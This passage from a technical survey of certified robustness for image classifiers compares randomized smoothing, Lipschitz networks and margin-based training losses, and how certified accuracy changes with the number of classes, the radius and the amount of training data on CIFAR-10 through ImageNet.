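Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with this radius do not give guarantees, because they estimate the slope only at x. On a smoothed LiResNet for CIFAR-10, the estimated radii brought the accuracy curve closer to the model's accuracy under attack. This suggests that ignoring the smoothness of the base network explains part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

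A guaranteed version needs a proved bound on L. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.5, a search around test inputs found a local constant of about 19, but the product of the layers' constants was almost 10 billion, which is far too loose a bound to improve the result. For LiResNet, which limits its constant by design, the search found 4.8 and the product was 6. At σ = 0.12 and p_i = 0.5, using L = 6 in the formula would still lower the slope of G_i by about 7%.

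### Smoothing only part of the network

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, add the noise after the first layer instead of to the image. They keep the local Lipschitz constant of that layer small and smooth the rest of the network. If the smoothed part has a certified radius R at the first layer's output, and the first layer has constant L_γ within distance γ of x, the radius for the image is

r = max over γ of min{R / L_γ, γ}.

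The cap at γ plays the same role as R in Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate. For example, R = 0.5 and a constant of 0.5 within distance 1 give a radius of 1. The drawback of a smaller constant is that it also brings the first layer's outputs for different classes closer together, which makes them easier to confuse under the same noise.

SPLITZ did best against other methods at large radii. On CIFAR-10, it certified 43.2% at radius 1, compared with 39.8% for the best earlier method compared. At radius 0.25 it reached 71.3%, while the diffusion-based system, which uses extra data, reached 79.3%. On ImageNet it was behind at radius 1, with 43.2% against 54.3%, and slightly ahead at radius 2, with 31.2% against 30.4%. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 test images, so the 0.8-point lead at radius 2 is well within sampling error. Zhong and Tandon's tables support their claim of a consistent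 improvement over existing methods only at the larger radii.

SPLITZ uses the shortcut for p_B, so its confidence bound does not depend on K. Its guarantee also needs a correct upper bound on the first layer's Lipschitz constant, but Zhong and Tandon compute the spectral norms with power iteration, which can underestimate them.

### The price of a probabilistic certificate

A Lipschitz network certifies an image with one forward pass, while smoothing needs 10,000 to 100,000, although these can run in parallel. In the experiment with the 5-Lipschitz network, smoothing took about 225 times as long per image. At that rate, 10,000 images would take two and a half hours instead of 40 seconds. The diffusion-based system needed about seven seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or roughly 20 hours for 10,000.

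The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 votes go to one class, the shortcut can certify at most 3.2σ at α = 0.001. Ten times as many samples raise this limit only to 3.8σ. A larger σ raises it too, but makes the images harder to classify.

The failure probability applies to each image separately, so with α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Lowering α to one in a million reduces the radius for a unanimous vote only from 1.60 to 1.50 at σ = 0.5. A deterministic certificate has no sampling error, but it requires a network with a small, proved Lipschitz constant. Smoothing doesn't require this, so it also works with standard transformers.

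## Training losses that widen the margin over many classes

A deterministic certificate divides the gaps between scores by Lipschitz constants, so a small constant helps only if training also produces large gaps. The training loss determines the size of the gaps. Most Lipschitz networks use a variant of cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class y. The variants differ in how far they push an example from the decision boundary and in which incorrect classes they push it away from.

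### Why cross-entropy leaves small margins

Cross-entropy raises the correct class's score at a rate of 1 − p_y, where p_y is that class's probability, and lowers each rival score at a rate of p_i, the rival's probability. In an ordinary network, p_y approaches 1 as the scores grow. A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its scores this way, so the probabilities stay close together.

A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of about 0.2 to certify a radius of 36/255. With 100 classes and all the other logits equal, raising the margin from 0 to 0.2 raises the correct class's softmax probability p_y only from 1% to 1.2%. The loss gradient on the correct class's logit is therefore almost the same for a certified image as for one on the decision boundary.

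The downward push can also fall mostly on rivals that don't determine the radius. Suppose one rival trails by 0.1 and 98 others each trail by 1. If the pairwise constants are equal, the closest rival determines the radius, but it receives only 2.4% of the push. The other 98 receive the rest because there are so many of them.

Multiplying all the scores by 10 would give the closest rival 99% of the push. Multiplying them by 100 would make p_y 99.995%, so the image would have almost no effect on training even though its certified radius is only 0.07. Cross-entropy can therefore leave small margins when the scores are too small or too large.

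### Temperature as a Lipschitz constant

Training can adjust the scale by dividing every score by a temperature T before the softmax. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, the divided scores have constant L/T, so training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature T is the same as training a network with constant 1/T on the plain loss. Applying a temperature after training leaves the certified radius unchanged, like any other rescaling of the scores.

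Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, make this equivalence explicit by dropping the temperature and setting L directly. They trained versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different fixed constants:

| L | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
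| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

From L = 4 upwards, a larger constant raises clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy. L = 1 is worse than L = 4 on every measure. At L = 128, the network still resists attacks of size 0.5 on a third of the images, but almost none can be certified even at 0.14, so much of the lost certified accuracy probably comes from a looser certificate.

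Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) chooses L by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. After each epoch, LiST finds the temperature T that best fits the network's probabilities to a held-out tenth of the training data, then replaces L with L/T. L therefore falls when the network is overconfident (T > 1) and rises when it is underconfident (T < 1). Once L settles, LiST freezes it and trains the network for another 100 epochs on all the training data.

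On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 whether it started at 0.01 or 10. Rescaling a 1-Lipschitz network after training does not achieve the same result as this search. Its best calibration factor was only 1.85, because training under the tighter limit had produced a different and much less accurate classifier.

The calibrated constant does not give the best certificates. At L ≈ 35, clean accuracy was 86.6% and certified accuracy was 34.5%, averaged over three runs. A second table in the paper gives only 25.8% for the same data set and constant, so the certified accuracy is uncertain.

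To make the network more robust, Chiron and colleagues subtract an offset ξ from the correct class's score in the loss, so that class needs a larger margin over the others to reach the same loss. With ξ = 3, the network certified 63.1% of images at a clean accuracy of 76.9%. A network with L fixed at 4 certified one point less and was one point more accurate on clean images. The LiST network was better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for L = 4.

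### Raising the rival scores

Subtracting ξ from the correct score has the same effect on the softmax as adding ξ to every rival. Lipschitz-margin training, the 2018 method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, derives the size of this addition from the certificate. For a target radius ε, its loss is

−log [ exp(f_y) / (exp(f_y) + Σ exp(f_i + √2 L ε)) ],

where the sum runs over all rivals i ≠ y. A raised rival stays below f_y exactly when the joint certificate exceeds ε for that rival. If L is not fixed, training can reduce the loss by widening the gaps or by lowering L. This loss greatly enlarged the certified radii of their small test network.

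It adds the same amount to every rival, even one whose score rises and falls with the correct score. GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, uses pairwise constants instead and adds an artificial class ⊥ that stands for "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the score of ⊥ is

f_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (f_i + ε L_ji),

where L_ji is the distance between the two rows of the last layer times the constant of the shared layers. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy over K + 1 classes:

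−log [ exp(f_y) / (Σ exp(f_i) + exp(f_⊥)) ],

where the sum now runs over all K real classes. At test time, the network returns ⊥ whenever f_⊥ exceeds the top score, and otherwise its prediction has a certified radius of at least ε.

GloRo does not fix L, so the network can cancel the effect of a temperature by rescaling its weights. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) reports little or no change in accuracy across a range of temperatures with GloRo on CIFAR-10.

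### Pushing against all rivals at once

For a correctly classified image, the score of ⊥ comes from a single rival class. The other rivals remain in the sum, but nothing is added to their scores for robustness. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes training inefficient when there are many classes. A training step moves the closest rival away, another class becomes the closest, and the next step may undo part of the earlier progress.

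In the first 100 epochs, the class with the second-highest score changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of training images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% in CIFAR-10. With more classes, more of them are likely to have scores close to the second-highest, so a small change in the weights can reorder them.

Their loss, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), therefore raises every rival. It starts from the certified distance to each one,

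κ_i = (f_y − f_i) / L_yi,

and limits it to the range from 0 to ε, which gives ε̃_i. The loss is

−log [ exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_i + ε̃_i L_yi) ],

where the sum includes the correct class with ε̃_y = 0. Each rival falls into one of three cases:

- If it scores higher than the correct class, κ_i is negative and ε̃_i is 0, so the loss uses its ordinary score.
- If it trails but could catch up within ε, the loss raises its score to a tie with f_y.
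- If it could catch up only beyond ε, the loss adds ε L_yi, and the raised score stays below f_y.

The optimizer has to treat ε̃_i as a constant. In a tie, f_i + κ_i L_yi simplifies to f_y, so differentiating through κ_i would cancel the rival's score f_i and leave no gradient to lower it.

EMMA mainly trains for correct predictions at first, then requires larger margins as the certified distances grow. Hu and colleagues compared it with a version that adds the full ε L_yi to every rival from the start, which amounts to Lipschitz-margin training with pairwise constants. They report that this fixed version could fit the data only with weaker data augmentation or a smaller ε, and that it performed worse overall, but they give no figures. They also increase ε during training, from 0.1 to 2 times the test radius.

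### An example with four scores

Suppose the correct class is class 1, the four scores are (2.0, 1.7, 1.6, 0.5), and the target radius is ε = 0.5. The pairwise constants between class 1 and classes 2, 3 and 4 are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes down the score of each incorrect class.

| Rival | Certified distance | Score plus ε L_1i | Push from GloRo | Push from EMMA |
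|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Class 3 | 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.333 | 2.2 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Class 4 | 1.5 / 1.0 = 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Classes 2 and 3 could both overtake class 1 within the target radius. GloRo sets f_⊥ = 2.2, the raised score of class 3, which is the closest rival by certified distance even though class 2 has the higher score. Class 3 receives a push of 0.49, of which 0.32 comes through ⊥. Class 2 receives only the push from its ordinary score. L_12 does not appear in the loss, so GloRo also does not directly train the network to reduce it.

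EMMA raises the scores of classes 2 and 3 to 2.0, level with class 1, so both get the same push. The loss also falls if either pairwise constant shrinks. Class 4 is already far enough away, and its raised score is only 1.0, so it gets about a third as much push as each of the others.

Suppose a training step lowers the score of class 3 from 1.6 to 1.45 and changes nothing else. Its raised score is then 2.05, below class 2's 2.1, so GloRo's extra push moves from class 3 to class 2, even though class 3's certified distance is only 0.458, still short of the target. Under EMMA, both classes remain tied with class 1, and the pushes do not change.

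### What the switch to EMMA gained

Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with GloRo's TRADES loss, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. They used a plain convolutional network (ConvNet) and their residual network LiResNet, both with 12 blocks and 256 channels. They measured certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

| Network and data set | Classes | Clean, TRADES | Clean, EMMA | Certified, TRADES | Certified, EMMA |
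|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.7% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 53.4% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| ConvNet, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 42.2% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79.6% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
| LiResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

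For LiResNet, the gain in certified accuracy grows with the number of classes, from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1.2 points. (The paper's main table gives the last result as 30.3% instead of 30.0%, which would make the gain 1.5 points.) For the plain network, the gains are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points, a less regular trend.

On the two data sets with many classes, EMMA lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points, more than it added in certified accuracy. Some of the gain in certified accuracy may therefore come from a different balance between accuracy and robustness rather than from a steadier target. Separating the two effects would require tuning the TRADES loss to the same clean accuracy as EMMA.

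### Rewarding the margin directly

Other losses reward large scores or margins without first setting a target radius. The hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein (hKR) loss, which Serrurier and colleagues proposed in 2021 for two classes, combines two terms. The DEEL libraries extend it to K classes by applying it to each score separately, one-versus-all. For class i, the loss is

(average of f_i over other classes) − (average of f_i over class i) + α · average of max(0, m − s_i f_i),

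where s_i is 1 for examples of class i and −1 for all others, m is the desired distance from zero, and α sets the weight of the hinge term. The total loss adds this up over all K classes.

The difference between the two averages is useful only because the network is 1-Lipschitz; otherwise training could increase it without limit by scaling up the scores. Under this constraint, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups of images, which measures how far the images of one group must move to turn it into the other. Maximizing this difference can still leave the scores of individual images on the wrong side of zero, so the hinge term penalizes every score that is on the wrong side or within m of zero.

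This loss pushes down every rival's score, regardless of the gap between that score and the correct class's. In the four-score example, all three rivals have positive scores, so they are pushed down equally. The push from the averages continues however far a rival falls behind. A loss based on gaps would concentrate on classes 2 and 3, which may explain why Béthune and colleagues had better results with such losses.

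Certificate regularization, from the same work by Singla and colleagues as Last Layer Normalization, keeps ordinary cross-entropy and subtracts a reward for the margin:

−log p_y − γ · max(0, f_y − max over i ≠ y of f_i).

The extra term widens the margin only over the runner-up, and only if the prediction is correct. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that the term switches on abruptly when a prediction becomes correct, and that its gradient grows without limit as p_y approaches 1, so that images with large margins dominate training.

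The second objection depends on measuring the gradient with respect to the probability. The gradient with respect to the scores, which the network outputs directly, is always γ. The problem remains in a milder form, because a further increase in margin lowers the loss as much for an image with ten times the margin it needs as for one that is barely correct.

The size of γ seems to matter little. When Losch and colleagues trained a ten-layer LipConvnet on Tiny ImageNet with four values of γ between 0.05 and 0.4, certified accuracy stayed between 21.1% and 21.5%. On CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues found that the term raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.275. It also increased the variance of the radii by more than a third, so the extra margin was spread unevenly.

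### Logit annealing

A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every image a large margin. The logit annealing loss of Lai and colleagues therefore reduces the weight of images that already have one:

−T (1 − p_y)^β log p_y,

where the network computes p_y after subtracting an offset ξ from the correct score and dividing all the scores by T. The usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The offset is large. With normalized rows in the last layer, Lipschitz-margin training would add this much only for a target radius of at least 1, about seven times 36/255.

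The factor (1 − p_y)^β reduces the weight. With two classes, it is 0.71 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2. Like cross-entropy, the loss pushes against each rival class according to its softmax probability. The temperature of 0.75 shifts some of that push towards the closest rivals.

Lai and colleagues compared the loss with plain cross-entropy on a ten-layer LipConvnet built from their own orthogonal layers:

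| Data set | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5% → 76.9% | 62.1% → 63.4% | 29.2% → 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.5% → 48.6% | 34.1% → 35.4% | 14.4% → 16.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.0% → 39.4% | 26.3% → 28.1% | 10.3% → 11.6% |

They conclude that the loss is more effective on larger data sets, but the gain is largest on Tiny ImageNet only at the smaller radius. At the larger radius, it is largest on CIFAR-10. The gain at 108/255 is about 12% of the starting value on all three data sets. The median certified radius on CIFAR-100 was 0.284, higher than with certificate regularization, and the radii varied less.

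On BRONet, a larger network from the same paper, the gains at 36/255 were between 0.4 and 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, at most 0.1 on CIFAR-100, 2.1 on Tiny ImageNet and 1.2 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. These gains did not rise steadily with the number of classes either.

These comparisons don't show how much the annealing contributes, because the loss also changes the offset and the temperature. Setting β to 0 would remove only the annealing, but the only values tested were 1, 3, 5 and 7. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% for all four values, while at 108/255 it fell from 17.2% to 16.1% as β increased.

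With 100 classes and a margin of 1 over every other class, p_y is only 0.3% after the offset, so the annealing factor is 0.99 even with β = 5. The factor stays close to 1 unless the margin over most other classes is much larger, which may be why β has so little effect.

### A loss measured in input distance

The calibrated loss of Losch and colleagues builds the Lipschitz constants into the softmax. Let r_i = (f_y − f_i)/L_yi be the certified distance to rival i. Their multi-class formula simplifies to

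log [ 1 + Σ exp((2ε − r_i)/σ) ], with σ = ε / log((1 − q)/q),

where the sum runs over the rivals and q is a setting that they call slack. A rival contributes much more than 1 to the expression in brackets if its certified distance is well below 2ε, and almost nothing if it is well above. A small q makes this transition sharp, and a larger q makes it gradual.

The loss gives the most weight to the rival classes with the smallest certified distances. In the four-score example with q = 0.01, class 3 gets 59% of the total weight, class 2 gets 40%, and class 4 gets almost none.

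Because the loss depends only on the distances r_i, multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves it unchanged. The Lipschitz constant therefore does not need to be small, although a weak penalty on L² stops it from growing without limit. One CIFAR-10 network trained with this loss had a largest pairwise constant of 709, compared with 15.8 for the same architecture trained with GloRo. The network trained with this loss still had higher certified accuracy, 61.3% against 58.4%.

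With the scale removed, q acts as the temperature. On another CIFAR-10 network, raising q lowered clean accuracy from 80% towards 68%, while certified accuracy peaked at 61.9% at q = 0.4.

Losch and colleagues replaced the loss in several existing systems with their own and adjusted ε and q so that clean accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This makes the comparison fairer than the one between EMMA and TRADES. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255. The numbers in the network names are layer counts, and XL is a very large residual network.

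| Network | Previous loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks | GloRo | 59.6% → 61.4% | – | 23.9% → 25.9% |
| LipConvnet-20 | Cross-entropy with certificate regularization | 62.6% → 64.2% | 34.8% → 35.1% | 21.0% → 26.0% |
| XL with CPL layers | The system's original loss | 64.4% → 65.9% | 33.4% → 36.3% | – |
| XL with SLL layers | Offset and temperature | 65.8% → 65.5% | 36.5% → 36.6% | – |

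The gain does not increase steadily with the number of classes. For LipConvnet-20, it was 1.6 points with ten classes, 0.3 with 100 and 5.0 with 200. In the last row, the calibrated loss brought practically no improvement. That system already used a loss with a fixed offset and temperature, and its layers fix the network's Lipschitz constant at 1. Losch and colleagues explain that the two losses are then nearly equivalent, because dividing by a constant that never changes has the same effect as using a fixed temperature.

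## Certified accuracy measured from 10 to 1,000 classes

Better losses raise certified accuracy by a few percentage points, but the differences between data sets are much larger. At a radius of 36/255, the best Lipschitz networks certify 82% of test images on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 41% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. ImageNet also has larger images, more training data and many classes that look alike, so this gap does not measure the effect of the number of classes alone.

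### The highest certified accuracies

Most of the highest figures come from LipNeXt, the network of orthogonal matrices and shifted channels that Hu and colleagues published in January 2026. Its main competitor is BRONet, a residual network by Lai and colleagues. BRONet's layers multiply the features by

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a matrix with more rows than columns that the optimizer can change freely. W reverses the part of the signal that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves every length. Unlike SOC and LOT, it needs no truncated series or repeated approximation. For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula at each spatial frequency.

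The table also includes the older LiResNet, whose Tiny-ImageNet result comes from a comparison by Menon and colleagues. "Generated" means the training set included images from a diffusion model. The last column gives certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Data set (classes) | Network | Parameters | Generated | Radius | Clean | Certified | Certified / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
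| CIFAR-10 (10) | BRONet | 68M | No | 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 87% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | No | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 86% |
| | BRONet | 68M | Yes | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 90% |
| | LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | BRONet | 68M | No | 36/255 | 54.3% | 40.2% | 74% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | No | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 77% |
| | BRONet | 68M | Yes | 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 80% |
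| | LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 87% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | BRONet | 75M | No | 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% | 70% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | No | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 77% |
| | LiResNet | 49M | Yes | 36/255 | 48.4% | 37.0% | 76% |
| ImageNet (1,000) | BRONet | 86M | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% | 76% |
| | LipNeXt | 2B | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 72% |
| | BRONet | 86M | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 78% |
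| | LiResNet | 51M | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% | 76% |
| | LipNeXt | 2B | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 55% |

In 2021, a network with Cayley layers had a certified accuracy of 61.4% on CIFAR-10 and 29.2% on CIFAR-100, a ratio of 48% between the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 figures. That ratio is 60% for LipNeXt without generated data and 68% with it. The number of classes did not change, so at least part of the earlier gap came from the networks and their training.

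With generated data on CIFAR-100, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 4.0 points, to 55.2%, at a radius of 36/255, but by only 0.7 points at 72/255 and 0.8 at 108/255. The larger gain looks odd beside the other two. It may be real, but the 55.2% figure needs an independent check.

The ranking also depends on the radius. At a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10, without generated data, an AOL network from 2022 has a certified accuracy of 49.0%, compared with 43.3% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. The AOL network's clean accuracy is only 71.6%. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the designs by performance because the best choice depends on the target radius and the available memory and computing power.

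These figures also ignore rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that the slack in a Lipschitz certificate does not reliably cover these errors. Even a formally verified certifier issued certificates that failed once the network ran in floating point, and someone who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. To address this, Murray separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores within the certified distance. LipNeXt would be a good candidate for this check because it trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits.

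### LipNeXt on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained 32-layer LipNeXt networks of two sizes on ImageNet. The smaller has 4,096 channels and one billion parameters, and the larger has 5,792 channels and two billion. They used the EMMA loss and no generated images. For each size, they trained one network for a radius of 36/255 and another for a radius of 1, the usual choice in work on randomized smoothing. The training radius rose to 1.5 times the test radius.

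At radius 1, the smaller LipNeXt network certified 21.1% of the test images and the larger one 22.4%, about eight points more than LiResNet's 14.2%. But the larger LipNeXt has 40 times as many parameters as LiResNet, so the comparison does not show which design is better at equal size. Diffusion-based randomized smoothing certifies about 54% of a sample of ImageNet images at this radius, but only with a probabilistic guarantee.

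At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt led BRONet by 3.6 points when neither used generated images, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet trained with two million of them. BRONet is about 23 times smaller, so the extra images nearly made up for the difference in size. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added only 0.9 points at this radius and 1.3 at radius 1.

Training was fast for networks this large. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt uses only shifts and ordinary matrix multiplications, which run well in 16-bit precision. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, and LiResNet's training occasionally overflowed at that precision.

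### What changes along with K

The four data sets differ in several ways besides the number of classes. The last column of this table shows how much each colour value in a picture changes, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, when a perturbation of size 36/255 is spread evenly over all of them.

| Data set | Classes | Training images | Images per class | Picture size | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
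| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 32 × 32 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 32 × 32 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 64 × 64 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.28 million | about 1,280 | usually 224 × 224 | 0.09 |

Certified accuracy does not always fall as the number of classes rises. BRONet certifies 29.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but 37.6% on ImageNet, which has 1,000, using networks of similar size. ImageNet's larger training set and larger images most likely more than offset the difficulty of the additional classes.

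Picture size matters because the radius is a Euclidean distance over all the pixel values. If we enlarge 32 × 32 pictures to 224 × 224 by repeating every pixel seven times in each direction, the distances between them grow by a factor of seven, so a radius of 36/255 becomes 0.99. A radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 is therefore closer to a radius of 1 on ImageNet, where LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 41.2% at 36/255. The match is only approximate, because real photographs contain fine detail that an enlarged small picture lacks.

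The radius alone has a large effect on certified accuracy. LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls by 18.8 points when the radius increases from 36/255 to 1, with the same 1,000 classes and the same architecture. This drop is more than half the 32-point gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 36/255 without generated data.

The classes also become more alike as their number grows. CIFAR-10 has classes such as trucks and frogs, while ImageNet has separate classes for more than a hundred breeds of dog. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the most closely matched pair. They have the same image size and total number of images, but CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class and finer distinctions between classes.

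### Certified accuracy as a share of clean accuracy

Certified accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that have a large enough certified radius, so a decline in it can be split into two parts. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt falls by about a third, from 85.0% to 57.4%, while the certified share of its correct predictions falls by about a tenth, from 86% to 77%. On a logarithmic scale, which makes the two parts add up, the drop in clean accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the decline in certified accuracy.

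The share does not follow K closely either. For BRONet without generated data, it is 87% with 10 classes, 74% with 100, 70% with 200 and 76% with 1,000. None of these certificates contains the factor √K from the stacking rule, so a steady decline would have to come from the margins the networks learn.

A network with a higher ratio can still certify fewer images. At radius 1 on ImageNet, LiResNet certifies 76% of its correct predictions and LipNeXt only 55%, but LipNeXt certifies more images in total.

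The ratio also understates the accuracy lost for robustness, because the Lipschitz limit lowers clean accuracy too. An ordinary convolutional network reaches about 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt trained without generated data.

### More data with the same classes

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, by Prach and Lampert, measures the effect of training data with K fixed. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on random fractions of CIFAR-10, scaling the number of epochs inversely with the amount of data so that every network received the same computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five percentage points. Extra computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

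The curve has a similar shape on other data sets. With very little data, it is almost flat near chance level, as on CIFAR-100. It then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images and flattens again near 100%, as on MNIST. Béthune and colleagues ran a comparable series on 2% to 100% of CIFAR-10. They left out data augmentation because altered copies of the images would have obscured the differences in sample size.

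As a rough estimate from the five-point rule, cutting the images per class from 5,000 to 500, which is 3.3 halvings, would lower certified accuracy by about 17 points. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 29 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so more than half of that gap could come from having fewer images of each class. This estimate may well be too high, because CIFAR-100 has as many images in total as CIFAR-10, and a network can learn features from one class that help it recognize another. The rule also comes from different networks.

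An eight-layer fully connected network in the same study certified almost all the CIFAR-10 training images even at radius 1 but did much worse on test images, so lack of capacity does not explain the low test results. Networks with 1-Lipschitz layers can also classify unperturbed test images well. Depending on a single setting in the loss, one architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified images, or 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy.

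A further experiment suggests why robust learning needs more data. Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis, which orders the directions in image space by how much the images vary along them. They removed the 17th to 512th directions, keeping the 16 strongest and the weak ones from the 513th onwards. An ordinary network's accuracy on the test images fell from 94% to 86%, while certified accuracy fell from 62% to 35%. The weak directions contain only 2% of the variation in the images, so a small perturbation can overwrite them, but an ordinary network can still use them to recognize the class.

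They also prove that the difference in data requirements can be extreme even with two classes. Suppose each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, plus a tiny one whose sign gives the label. The label is also an arbitrary function of the large coordinates. An ordinary classifier can always be right by using the tiny coordinate. A small perturbation can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the label for each combination of large coordinates separately. With n training examples and d equal to log₂ n + 7, rounded up, the examples cover at most 1/64 of the combinations. The classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

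### Generated images

Diffusion models can enlarge a training set without collecting new photographs. Lai and colleagues' results with BRONet show the effect on three data sets. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the gain divided by the number of times the training set doubled.

| Data set | Original images | Generated images | Certified at 36/255 | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
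| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 4 million | 70.6% → 78.3% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1 million | 40.2% → 49.1% | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 2 million | 37.6% → 40.7% | 2.3 |

All three values are well below five points. One likely reason is that a generator trained on the same data set adds less information than new photographs would. Prach and Lampert also found that the benefit of generated data eventually shrinks unless the network grows too. Comparing the data sets provides little evidence about K because they received very different amounts of additional data.

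Generated images also make it useful to enlarge the network. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt further raised its clean accuracy on the CIFAR data sets but lowered its certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. However, some generated images add information from outside the data set. The model that filtered one widely used collection for CIFAR-10 was trained on 940 million other images.

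The choice of Lipschitz layer affects certified accuracy less than the training data does. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same overall design and trained each version with generated images. Certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.4% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100, even though memory limits forced some versions to use fewer layers.

### 400 classes and 1,000 classes

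Two of Hu and colleagues' results nearly isolate the effect of the number of classes, K. To save computing time while comparing network shapes, they trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. One of these networks has the same 32 layers and 4,096 channels as the one-billion-parameter network trained on all 1,000 classes, and both results are for radius 1.

| Classes | Clean | Certified at 1 | Certified / clean |
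|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 40.2% | 21.1% | 52% |

The data source and the radius are the same, and the number of images per class is nearly the same. Certified accuracy is 8.9 percentage points lower with 1,000 classes, a relative decline of 30%. As with the two CIFAR data sets, most of the decline comes from lower clean accuracy.

The number of classes has a large effect compared with network size. On 400 classes, a LipNeXt with 1,024 channels and about 64 million parameters reached 40.5% clean and 22.9% certified accuracy. The two-billion-parameter network did about as well on all 1,000 classes.

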